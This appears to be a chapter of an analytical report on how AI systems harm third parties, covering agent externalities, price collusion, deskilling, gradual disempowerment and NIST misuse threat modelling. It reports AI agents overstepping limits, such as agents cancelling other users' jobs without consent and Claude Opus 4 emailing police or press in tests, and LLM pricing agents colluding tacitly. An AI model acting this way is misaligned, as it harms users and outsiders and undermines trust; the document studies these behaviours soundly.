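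A company that sells an AI assistant wants its subscribers to renew, which gives it the kind of interest Hardin describes. It usually has no such relationship with the people the assistant bargains with or writes about.

A framework can define "trustworthy" more widely. *Are You Worthy of My Trust?* (Dacon, 2023) defines trustworthy AI as systems designed to benefit both people and society "while posing no risk of potential harm". This definition covers the pedestrians, but no car or chatbot could meet it. A usable definition has to state whom besides the user a system should protect, and how much harm to them is too much.

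### Direct and social alignment

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) makes the same distinction for AI alignment. A system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of the effect on anyone else. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with those of society and take into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

Direct alignment takes three steps: the operator works out what they want, the operator conveys it to the system, and the system turns it into actions. A phone assistant that is told to "call Jon" and calls the user's boss instead of his brother fails at the second step. Social alignment changes the first step, because the goals have to come from society.

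In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, and it also makes them more politically polarised. If this dismays Mark, they call it a failure of direct alignment, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on, they call it a failure of social alignment. The software and its effects on the public are the same in both cases, so no test of the software alone could tell the two failures apart.

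Society's goals are also hard to establish. Suppose a user tells an assistant that he plans to hurt someone, and three people rank what it should do:

- The first prefers keeping quiet to warning the victim, and warning the victim to telling the police.
- The second prefers warning the victim to telling the police, and telling the police to keeping quiet.
- The third prefers telling the police to keeping quiet, and keeping quiet to warning the victim.

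Two of the three prefer keeping quiet over warning the victim, two prefer warning the victim over telling the police, and two prefer telling the police over keeping quiet, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, any method of combining rankings that meets a few modest conditions must let one person decide everything.

Korinek and Balwit respond with a weaker requirement. They count a system as socially aligned if it never goes against the rankings that people broadly agree on. This leaves the system a lot of freedom, because people may broadly agree that one option is better than two others without agreeing on how to rank those two. A company's AI can take customers from a competitor and still count as socially aligned, even though this seriously harms the competitor, because most societies accept competition within the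 law.

Their "operator" covers both whoever builds a system and whoever uses it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel et al., 2024) separates these roles and describes alignment as a relationship between four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. An assistant can go wrong by favouring one party at another's expense, such as by manipulating its user to serve the developer's goals. A shopping assistant wrongs its user if it steers them to the developer's business partners. An assistant that works like the getaway driver serves its user but wrongs other people.

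Gabriel and colleagues think an intuitive sense of proportion will often be enough to recognise when an assistant has gone wrong. They also warn that what human raters prefer during training may differ from what is good for society. Such a difference seems likely when raters judge how well an answer serves the person asking, since the people the answer might harm do not rate it.

### An externality in numbers

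Korinek and Balwit use "externality" to mean an AI system's effect on people who have not agreed to it and receive no compensation. Externalities can be positive, as when a tool for scientific discovery benefits far more people than its developer can charge.

For a negative case, suppose five patients need a hospital scan. One has an AI agent that books five appointments, keeps the most convenient and cancels the other four at the last minute. Having the choice is worth $50 to the agent's user. The other four patients have to wait longer, which costs them $40 each. The total effect is $50 − 4 × $40 = −$110. The agent has made no mistakes, and if it were faster at finding appointments, the others might wait even longer.

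If all five patients have such agents and the effects simply add up, each patient gains $50 from their own agent and loses $40 to each of the other four. Each is then $110 worse off than if nobody had an agent, even though every agent serves its own user well. But a patient who gave up their agent while the others kept theirs would be $160 worse off than if nobody had one.

The hospital could charge $160, equal to the other patients' loss, for holding the extra appointments. The user who gains only $50 would stop. Someone who gains $200, perhaps because they have to arrange a carer and transport, would pay, and the hospital could give the money to the patients who wait. Korinek and Balwit prefer such charges to a ban when people do too much of something that is useful in smaller amounts. But the hospital would have to know who was holding the appointments and what the delays cost.

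### Faces, rents and reviews

The harm that accurate face recognition does to third parties is harder to judge, because it depends on how the system is used. Suppose police film a protest by 1,000 people. One system correctly identifies 700 of them and wrongly names 50 people who were not there. A more accurate one identifies 990 and wrongly names five. If the police punish everyone they identify, the more accurate system spares 45 people who were not there but exposes 290 more protesters to punishment. If the police are looking for a kidnapper in the crowd, it helps both to identify more people correctly and to name fewer wrongly.

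Fairness tests can also favour changes that increase the harm. A system that recognises members of a persecuted minority less accurately than other people would score badly for fairness, but correcting this would make them easier to persecute. A privacy entry such as NIST's at least gives an evaluator a place to record the harm.

In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the authorities had violated a man's right to private life by using face recognition to identify him after a peaceful solo protest, and then to find and arrest him in the Moscow metro. The software had identified him correctly. Russia had already left the Council of Europe, which the court belongs to, so the ruling had little practical force. Laws are a weak protection when the user is the government that makes them. Even well-meaning governments may have outdated laws. Korinek and Balwit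 point out that nobody needed to restrict mass surveillance when it took too much labour to be practical.

In a negotiation, a landlord's AI agent works out from a tenant's messages that she has to move within three days. Similar flats cost $1,200 a month, but the agent holds out for $1,500 and gets it without lying. The landlord gains the $300 a month that the tenant loses, so the total in dollars is unchanged, unlike in the scan example. This outcome is acceptable by a standard that only adds up everyone's money, but not by one that looks at the worst-off person. Korinek and Balwit describe both standards, and people disagree about which is right. They agree much more widely that the agent should not lie to the tenant or threaten her.

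Fake reviews are the easiest of these cases to judge. If a restaurant owner asks a model for 50 reviews by imaginary diners, better writing will mislead more customers and take more business from honest rivals. The US Federal Trade Commission banned fake reviews in 2024, including those written by AI. A provider that refuses the owner is applying that public decision, but it would have none to apply if it refused to bargain hard for a landlord. The provider still has to recognise the owner's request as fake, and a real diner might ask for help with exactly the same text.

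### What happened when every user had an agent

The scan example assumed that the agents were good at getting what their users wanted. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested current models in 77 simulated scenarios where several users needed the same limited resource. In one version, a single agent acted for everyone. In another, each user had their own agent, and the agents could message one another. The table shows the results for two of the five models.

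| Shared resource and measure | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes: share of best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

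In a fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one user made a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent met that request about twice as often as a team of agents did.

Much of this gap came from poor coordination. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. The agent placing a group order had nearly always been sent the special request, but the message was in view for only 47–67% of orders. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 attempts with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. The request survived in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% without the check. These coordination failures are not capability harms, because a team that reads its messages is working better.

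In the computing budget scenario, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without their consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, while Opus 5 never did. A Claude model judged whether people had consented, and the researchers did not check its verdicts against human judgements. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it. This is the reverse of the scan example, because individual users lost out while the group tended to do better. An evaluator who scored only total value could reward agents for overriding other users.

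The clinic results also complicate the idea that agents should give way to other people more. The clinic was fully booked, so seeing an urgent patient meant moving a routine one. When Opus 5's agents failed, they had often booked the urgent patient for a later day, while Sonnet 5's had often offered an alternative such as a waiting list. The researchers then told every agent not to accept a substitute for a same-day visit, to use relevant information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, higher than the single agent's rate in both cases. Success also required rebooking the displaced patient, so the agents that succeeded pressed the urgent patient's claim without abandoning the routine patient.

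### Loyalty and its limits

An assistant that weighs the interests of third parties may become paternalistic. It might refuse to help a tenant sue a small landlord because the landlord would suffer. Korinek and Balwit acknowledge an extreme form of this danger, in which someone who acts for society but misjudges what society wants, or doesn't notice when that changes, becomes a dictator. One company's misjudgement could affect millions of conversations at once.

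Assistants could also be disloyal, for instance by telling the other side in a negotiation the most their user would pay, or they could inform on their users. In tests before its release in May 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed the police or the press about apparent wrongdoing when it had the tools to do so and was told to act boldly.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why it is risky for an assistant to report users to the police. Suppose an assistant has a million users, of whom 100 are planning serious harm. It correctly reports 90% of these and wrongly reports 0.1% of everyone else. That makes 90 correct reports and about 1,000 false ones, or about 11 innocent people for every guilty one. If the assistant refused to help instead, the same errors would inconvenience about 1,000 people without involving the police, so refusing needs much weaker evidence than reporting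 does.

One proposal is that the assistant should do nothing for the user that the user could not lawfully do in person. This rules out the fake reviews and leaves the landlord free to bargain. But it doesn't protect people from a repressive government, and someone must update the law when AI makes a new kind of harm easy.

The professions offer more detailed models. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, lawyers may not help a client commit fraud or lie to the other side, but they don't have to get the other side a fair deal. They may break a confidence to prevent someone's death or serious injury. California requires more of therapists. A patient there told his therapist that he planned to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and then killed her. In 1976 the state's supreme court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people their patients threaten. Lawyers and therapists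 usually know their clients and can ask a colleague for advice. An AI assistant may have only a few lines of text to judge by, and what looks like a threat could be a novelist's request for help with a story.

Some professional duties do not protect outsiders. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) proposes judging AI assistants by the duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour that a developer may owe to users. These duties would rule out the shopping assistant that secretly favours the developer's partners, but not the getaway driver, who could fulfil all four towards the robbers.

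Published rules can address part of the worry about disloyalty. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, sets out how the company's models should behave and whose instructions take priority. If a company states in advance when its assistant will refuse or report something, users can decide what to tell it, and outsiders can check whether it follows the rules. Korinek and Balwit think rules for AI can sometimes be easier to enforce than rules for people, since bias is easier to establish in a lending algorithm than in the separate decisions of many loan officers. But publishing a rule doesn't make it fair, and the people it is meant to protect may have had no part in writing it.

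### Making developers pay

Another way to protect third parties is to make developers compensate them. The SAFE AI Act, outlined on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers, with civil penalties for violations. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the discussion draft would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The proposal is not law, and most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

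The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI did not intend, is the clearest example of what this liability would cover. Making OpenAI pay for such damage would give it a financial reason to isolate its tests better.

The word "unintended" excludes many of the other cases, though how many depends on whose intentions count. If an agent breaks into a hospital on an intruder's instructions, the intruder, as the user, intended the action, but the developer probably did not. If the model only writes the exploit and the intruder runs it, the model may not have taken any action against the hospital. In the face recognition, rent negotiation and scan appointment cases, the system does what its user wants and may do exactly what its developer built it to do.

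Victims may still be able to sue the user under existing law, though this works better against a restaurant owner than against an anonymous extortionist or a government. Other proposals might cover more cases. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The European Union withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, but Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes renewed calls for such legislation after recent incidents with AI agents, including harm during testing.

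If developers were liable for everything their users do, a developer would pay for all the damage an intruder causes but receive only a subscription fee from the security tester who prevents a similar break-in, so it might refuse to serve either of them. Even very broad liability would do little for the patients waiting for a scan. Each has lost $40, which is too little to sue over, and probably doesn't know that someone else's agent was holding the appointments.

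## Social harm without a malicious user

A hospital could check its calendar to find whose agent was holding the extra scan appointments, but some harms are harder to trace because they appear only across a whole market, profession or body of work. Every system involved may meet its specification and satisfy its users. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed their structural perspective for cases like these, and the best-studied example involves prices.

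### Pricing software that stops competing

Suppose two petrol stations on the same road each make €1,000 a day at a high price and €600 at a competitive one. A station that undercuts the other makes €1,600 a day until its rival responds. The rival then keeps its price low for a week before both return to the high price. If the rival takes a week to respond, undercutting earns an extra €4,200 and then costs €2,800, so it pays. If the rival's software responds within an hour, undercutting earns an extra €25 and still costs €2,800. Faster software can therefore keep prices high without any agreement between the owners, an outcome economists call tacit collusion.

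Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple algorithms would find such a strategy by themselves. They used Q-learning, in which each algorithm keeps a table of how much long-run profit it expects from each price, given the prices both firms charged last time. After each round, it updates the entry it has just used:

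new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α sets how fast the algorithm learns and δ sets how much weight it gives future profit. It also occasionally sets a random price.

Pairs of these algorithms usually settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below the monopoly level, the price that would maximise their combined profit. Their profits ended up about 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. If one cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually returned to the earlier price. They could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

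High prices can also come from software that has failed to learn what is profitable. Calvano and colleagues point out that sellers would soon drop such software, and they show that their own algorithms made close to the best possible choices. Software that works this well would score highly for reliability while making buyers pay more, so failure-oriented properties would not capture the harm.

The algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, which could take years in a real shop. Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion that the agents avoid competing. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. When the instructions repeated the importance of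 profit, the agents made nearly as much as a monopolist would. When the instructions mentioned that lower prices usually sell more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

Fish and colleagues also inserted sentences about avoiding a price war into the agents' notes, and the agents then set higher prices. This is good evidence that worry about price wars helps cause the behaviour. An August 2026 version of their paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2.

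Real sellers differ, which may protect buyers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the sellers in a simulated market, using agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1. A "patient" agent is told to care about long-term profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that wants profit now | 10% |
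| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The results in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) are less reassuring. Lee put models from four companies into markets with four sellers and found that mixing them did not by itself lower prices. Sellers that all used Claude or all used Gemini got 72–79% of the extra profit a monopolist would make, while those that all used DeepSeek got 24%. Sellers that all used GPT got none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level. This overpricing is an ordinary failure, since it costs the sellers money too, and a profitability test would detect it.

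How a seller sets up its agent can also affect whether prices stay high. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied markets where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Seven standard learning algorithms, not including Q-learning, were paired in every combination, and 25 of the 28 markets became competitive. Language-model agents kept prices high against copies of themselves when they saw the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every round. Agents that worked from summaries and only occasionally updated their strategy moved towards competitive prices.

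The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as faster responses to rivals, and found them at about 20% of stations. Stations that adopt new software may differ from the rest in other ways, so they estimated the software's effect from how widely each station's brand had adopted it.

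Clark and Ershov (2023), two of Assad's co-authors, summarise the study's results in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They report that adopting algorithmic pricing raised margins by about 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if every station adopted it, but Assad and colleagues found no rise there if only some did. Stations without local competitors saw no increase either. Better demand forecasts should have helped those stations too, so weaker competition is the more likely explanation for the higher margins.

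This is fairly strong causal evidence for one market and an older kind of software, but the researchers had to infer adoption, and brands may have made other changes at the same time. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the brands or software companies. For language models, the evidence still comes from simulations, because real sellers have not used them for long enough.

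### Better stories that are more alike

AI writing tools may improve each piece of work while making the collection less varied. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) randomly assigned 293 people to write an eight-sentence story with no AI help, one story idea from GPT-4, or up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had AI help.

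Stories by writers who could get five ideas from AI scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (roughly, how suitable and publishable they were) than stories by unaided writers. The gains were largest for the least creative writers and small for the most creative. But the stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser converted each story into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared it with the average of the others in its group. The increase in similarity was about 9–11% of the full range of similarity scores among unaided writers.

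A test that scores one story at a time would miss this loss, and would even record a rise in novelty. To detect it, an evaluator has to compare many outputs. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, a review of creativity research, includes a measure that does this, based on how widely a set of ideas varies in meaning. The measure would be useful in a framework, but it does not show whether any particular output falls short.

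Random assignment makes the causal evidence for these stories strong. It is less clear that AI itself was responsible, because the unaided writers received no ideas from anyone, and a single book of story prompts might also have made their work more alike. The review also finds that the evidence doesn't establish one mechanism behind the various ways AI suggestions narrow people's ideas. *Creativity beyond the isolated mind*, another review, stresses that the effects depend on how people use the tools.

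It is also uncertain whether this is a capability harm. Writers would have ignored useless ideas, so the tool had to be fairly good to have this effect, but a better one might offer each writer different ideas. The size of the harm also depends on the reader. Someone who reads three stories a year just gets better stories, whereas a publisher looking through thousands for something unusual has fewer unusual stories to choose from.

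### Doctors who rely on an accurate tool

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and an AI tool can mark possible growths on the screen. If doctors come to rely on the marks, they may search less carefully when the tool is off.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues found signs of this in Poland. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the researchers compared unassisted procedures in the three months before and after four centres introduced such a tool. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed doctors before they had a tool, while they used it and after they stopped.

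| Doctors | Unassisted, before | Using the tool | Unassisted, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The figures are the share of procedures in which the doctor found a growth. The Polish study counted adenomas, which can turn into cancer, while the Norwegian trial counted polyps of at least 5 mm.

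The Polish result is only an early warning, because the researchers did not randomly assign anyone, and differences in patients, the season or a longer trend could explain some or all of the fall. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss or gain of skill in either group after the doctors stopped using the tool. They suggest the Polish doctors, who were still using AI for other patients, may have had a temporary loss that fades once they stop using the tool.

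The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a serious loss, though. For experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. These doctors also found no more polyps with the tool than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

Testing the tool's accuracy would not reveal doctors' loss of skill, so a hospital would have to test them with the tool switched off. The tool's reliability still matters, because the loss hurts patients only when the tool is absent or wrong. Suppose a tool raises detection from 28% to 34% when it is on, while doctors' unaided detection falls from 28% to 22%. The hospital then finds more growths overall than before if it uses the tool in more than half of procedures. A tool that rarely breaks down would reduce the harm, although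 it might give doctors less reason to keep practising without it.

### Jobs and the labour share

If a company replaces its translators with a model, accuracy and reliability scores would not measure the job losses, and would tend to rise as the model became a better substitute. If the model translates badly, as sometimes happens when companies replace people with software, an accuracy test would detect the bad translations but still not the job losses.

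Evidence that AI has displaced workers across the economy is much weaker than the evidence on prices. Workers' share of US income has been declining since about 2000, long before companies could use today's language models.

A falling labour share does not by itself show that AI caused the fall or that anyone lost a job. Suppose workers receive $50 of every $100 of income. If their pay grows by 2% while total income grows by 4%, they receive $51 of $104, or about 49%, even if everyone keeps their job. Profits can grow faster than pay because companies face less competition or workers have less bargaining power. Spending on AI data centres could also raise profits before AI replaces any workers.

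Productivity figures are a rough check on whether companies are producing much more with far fewer people. If they were, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. But national averages can hide large losses in a few occupations, such as translation.

Researchers could get better evidence by comparing similar companies that adopted AI at different times and following their workers, including those who found jobs elsewhere. They would also need to count the gains, such as cheaper translation for people who could not afford it before. Even if the net gain were large, the translators might not have received any of it.

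### Gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends worries about particular institutions to society as a whole. It argues that small steps in AI development could end in an existential catastrophe, even without a sudden breakthrough or an openly hostile AI.

The argument starts from why institutions serve people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so both have to give people some of what they want. If AI can do more of this work at lower cost, each company or ministry has a reason to depend on people less, and a company that refuses may lose business to one that doesn't. As institutions need people less, people have less power to correct them, and the change may become irreversible.

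No property focused on failure would capture this process, because each system could do its job well throughout. The European requirement of human agency and oversight comes closer to capturing it, but usually applies to one system at a time. An official could approve every decision an AI makes while the ministry gradually lost the ability to work without it.

The full argument has no direct causal evidence, since it concerns a future that has not happened. The petrol stations show that sensible separate decisions can leave the public worse off, which supports one step of the argument but provides little evidence about catastrophe. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption could fail, because institutions that decay badly enough may stop producing the chips, electricity and investment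 that AI needs.

The first step is also open to doubt. Pensioners receive a great deal from governments that don't need their labour, partly because they vote. Much therefore depends on whether votes and legal rights would still be effective if most people lost their economic importance. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI would weaken people's political and economic influence together. Past experience can't settle this, because governments have always needed at least some people to run them.

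### Whether these are risks of an AI system

One could object that all this belongs to competition, labour or education policy. A pricing agent can't collude alone, so an engineer who tests it in isolation will find nothing wrong. Competition authorities can act on high prices whatever causes them, and medical schools already decide which skills doctors should keep. A framework for engineers that covered every social effect of AI might also be too broad to use.

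The objection is right about who can fix most of these harms, but that doesn't mean the people who build and deploy AI can ignore them. NIST's framework lists harm to society as a potential harm of AI, including damage to democratic participation and access to education. It also lists harm to connected systems such as global finance. An organisation following the framework therefore can't dismiss a harm just because it occurs outside the software, although NIST's definitions of accuracy, reliability and robustness wouldn't help to measure it.

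Daniel Glad, a senior official for criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, made a similar point in a September speech covered by Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026). He warned that a company's AI governance is not enough if it covers risks such as privacy and cybersecurity but not antitrust.

Design choices also affect the size of the harm. Fish and colleagues changed prices by rewording a few lines of instructions, and Bichler and colleagues found that whether prices stay high can depend on the information an agent receives. A developer could test an agent in simulated markets before selling it. Regulators could do the same, and Calvano and colleagues see this as an advantage over human sellers, because nobody can put a person back in the same situation to see what they would do. The results would still depend on which rivals the tester chose.

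Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, divides structural risks into three connected categories: those that start from existing social structures, those that start from AI systems, and harmful feedback loops. The petrol market could involve all three. Stations already watched each other's prices, the software let them respond faster, and higher margins could persuade stations elsewhere to buy it. An investigation that looked at only the technology or only the institutions around it would miss part of the cause.

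*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on an effective altruism forum, treats structure mainly as a perspective rather than a fixed list of risks. It compares the problem to preventing avalanches, where looking at the steepness of the trails may help more than stopping each hiker who might set one off. On this view, asking what share of AI risk is structural makes little sense, because incentives can also contribute to accidents and misuse. This seems a better guide than sorting harms into separate categories, but it gives evaluators nothing to score. Kilian's proposed methods, such as scenario mapping and simulation, are more practical, but they explore what might happen and don't provide a threshold for passing an evaluation.

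### Responsibility when no one acts wrongly

The law distinguishes degrees of fault, and a comment on the forum post lists five: intending a harm, knowing it will be a side effect, knowing it might be, failing to realise something one should have realised, and causing an accident that nobody could have expected. A seller who installed pricing software in 2017 might have fallen into the last category. A seller who installs it today, after years of published experiments, and never checks its effect on competition looks closer to negligent.

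Companies can't avoid the question by blaming the software. Fish and colleagues quote Glad's earlier speech, *Old Crime, New Code*: "'The model did it' is not compliance." In July 2026, a US appeals court allowed a case against Atlantic City hotels to go ahead. According to Morrison Foerster, the plaintiffs say the hotels gave private data to a shared pricing platform, knew their competitors were doing the same, and nearly always followed its recommendations. The court has not decided whether the hotels broke the law.

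A court could treat the hotels' alleged data sharing as an agreement. It may find nothing similar when two sellers separately buy pricing software and watch each other's public prices. Clark and Ershov say that in most jurisdictions a company doesn't break competition law by independently adopting such software. Some economists therefore want authorities to prohibit particular pricing rules, such as automatic punishment of price cuts, as well as looking for communication between sellers. Such a ban might be hard to apply to a language model, because nobody has written down its pricing rules.

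Responsibility also depends on whether one person's choice makes a difference. In the German markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, so a single owner could have prevented the increase by refusing. But a single writer who gives up AI barely increases the variety of published stories, so blaming each writer for the loss of variety seems pointless. A company whose model supplies ideas to millions of writers could make those ideas more varied.

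Someone can also have a duty to repair a harm they aren't to blame for. A hospital that buys an accurate tool in good faith has done nothing wrong, but it is best placed to arrange regular practice without the tool. A government can pay to retrain translators even if no employer treated them unfairly. Gradual disempowerment is the hardest case, because no single body has authority over all the companies and governments whose choices would together cause it. Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination and broad regulation, which would need the cooperation of institutions that may gain from relying on people less.

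## Threat modelling, which starts from the attacker

In threat modelling, security specialists try to work out an attacker's plan before the attacker does. Someone planning a ransom attack on a hospital, for example, must find a way in, take control of something valuable and get paid. The harms that pricing software causes across a market are different because they can occur without anyone planning them.

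A hospital's security staff might begin with a diagram of the network, showing the public website, the staff laptops, the server that holds patient records and the connections between them. For each part, they ask who might attack it, what the attacker would want and how the attacker could get it. A thief who wants to sell records will behave differently from a former employee who wants revenge. The staff then decide which attacks to guard against, and later check whether the defences work.

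Some methods divide an attack into stages. In 2011 the arms company Lockheed Martin published one called the "kill chain", whose seven stages run from scouting the target to achieving the attacker's aim. An attacker has to complete every stage, so defenders can stop the attack at any of them.

Specialists also use threat modelling to protect AI systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft NIST taxonomy (Hamin, 2026), classifies attacks on these systems partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For example, someone who can only send questions to a model has fewer options than someone who can tamper with its training data. The model is the target of these attacks, but when an intruder uses a model to attack a hospital, the model is a tool. The threat modeller then has to ask what the model adds to the intruder's other tools.

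### NIST's threat profile

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025) adapts threat modelling to this situation. It is voluntary guidance, mainly for companies that develop models, from NIST's AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI. NIST advises developers to write a list of threat profiles before they train a model. Each profile has four parts, shown here with an invented example.

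| Part of the profile | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Small criminal groups that can use ordinary hacking tools but rarely find new flaws |
| Chain of tasks | Get a staff login, take control of the records server, copy and lock the records before staff notice, collect a ransom |
| Model's relevance to each task | Very useful for taking control of the server, since it can find a flaw and write an exploit; little use for the rest |
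| Harm | Delayed treatment, leaked records and the cost of recovery |

One capability can appear in several profiles. NIST's example is the automated search for software flaws, which a criminal organisation and a nation state might use in different ways. Criminals who break into a hospital's network want to be paid quickly, while a state might prefer to stay there unnoticed for years. Their later tasks and the harm would differ, even if both used the same model to get in.

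Developers can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so NIST suggests forecasting its capabilities from "proxy models", meaning similar models already in use. Developers can look at how people have misused them and how well those models' safeguards have worked. If the forecast is uncertain, NIST advises testing the new model more often during training. It also recommends adding threat profiles as developers learn of new kinds of misuse.

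For chemical and biological weapons, NIST separates states, which often have expert scientists and specialised facilities, from three sample attackers without a state behind them:

- an organised violent group with some funding and possible access to a laboratory;
- an individual with advanced scientific training;
- a lone person or small group with little expertise and few resources.

Developers can then compare these attackers' expertise, time, access to materials and skill at using models, including getting past safeguards. The laboratory trial with 153 novices is most informative about people with little expertise, and much less informative about the trained scientist.

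NIST published its first draft in July 2024 and the second in January 2025, after comments from more than 70 experts. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the second draft puts more emphasis on marginal risk and adds long appendices on cyber, chemical and biological misuse. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the guidance five days after the second draft came out. An August 2025 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) still described the project as active. NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026.

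### Likelihood, impact and marginal risk

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how large it would be. For each profile, it asks developers to estimate both, in numbers as well as words if possible. It doesn't prescribe a formula, but a simple one is:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × average harm per success

The model affects only some of these quantities. NIST writes that misuse risks "are not a function of the model alone", because they also depend on attackers' motives and resources, how companies build the model into products, and society's defences. It adds that in some cases, controls on physical materials may affect the real risk much more than the model does.

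NIST applies its guidance only to marginal risk. To estimate this, a developer first works out what attackers can already do with existing models and other digital tools, then considers whether the new model would make attacks cheaper, more frequent, larger or more effective. NIST also recommends considering how many people might want to carry out the attack, because even a model that is very useful for a crime may add little risk if hardly anyone wants to commit it.

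### A ransom attack in four steps

Suppose criminal groups make 2,000 attempts a year to hold hospitals to ransom. The table shows the chance that a group completes each step after completing the earlier ones. All the numbers are invented.

| | Nobody has the model | Only criminals have it | Criminals and hospitals have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a staff login | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Take control of the records server | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
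| Copy and lock the records before staff notice | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Collect a ransom | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 3% | 9% | 4.5% |
| Successful attacks per year | 60 | 180 | 90 |

The model adds 120 successful attacks a year if only criminals have it, and 30 if hospitals also use it to spot intruders sooner. At an average loss of $2 million per attack, the marginal harm is $240 million a year in the first case and $60 million in the second.

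Yet the model is the same in both cases. It has the same scores for accuracy, reliability and robustness, and on any test of exploit writing or refusal. An evaluator who tests only the model can't tell which outcome to expect, because that depends on what hospitals do.

Hospitals may not get this benefit automatically. After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days, according to CSIS. AI can therefore speed up an investigation, but Hugging Face is an AI company, and the intruders had already got in. If only half of hospitals used the model and criminals picked targets at random, there would be 135 successful attacks a year. If criminals learned to avoid the protected hospitals, there could again be 180, all at unprotected hospitals.

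The example also shows why a profile has to define the harm carefully. The last row counts ransoms paid, but patients suffer as soon as the records are locked. Counting the attacks that lock records gives 120, 360 and 180. Better backups might let more hospitals refuse to pay, which would reduce ransom payments without preventing the first few days of disruption.

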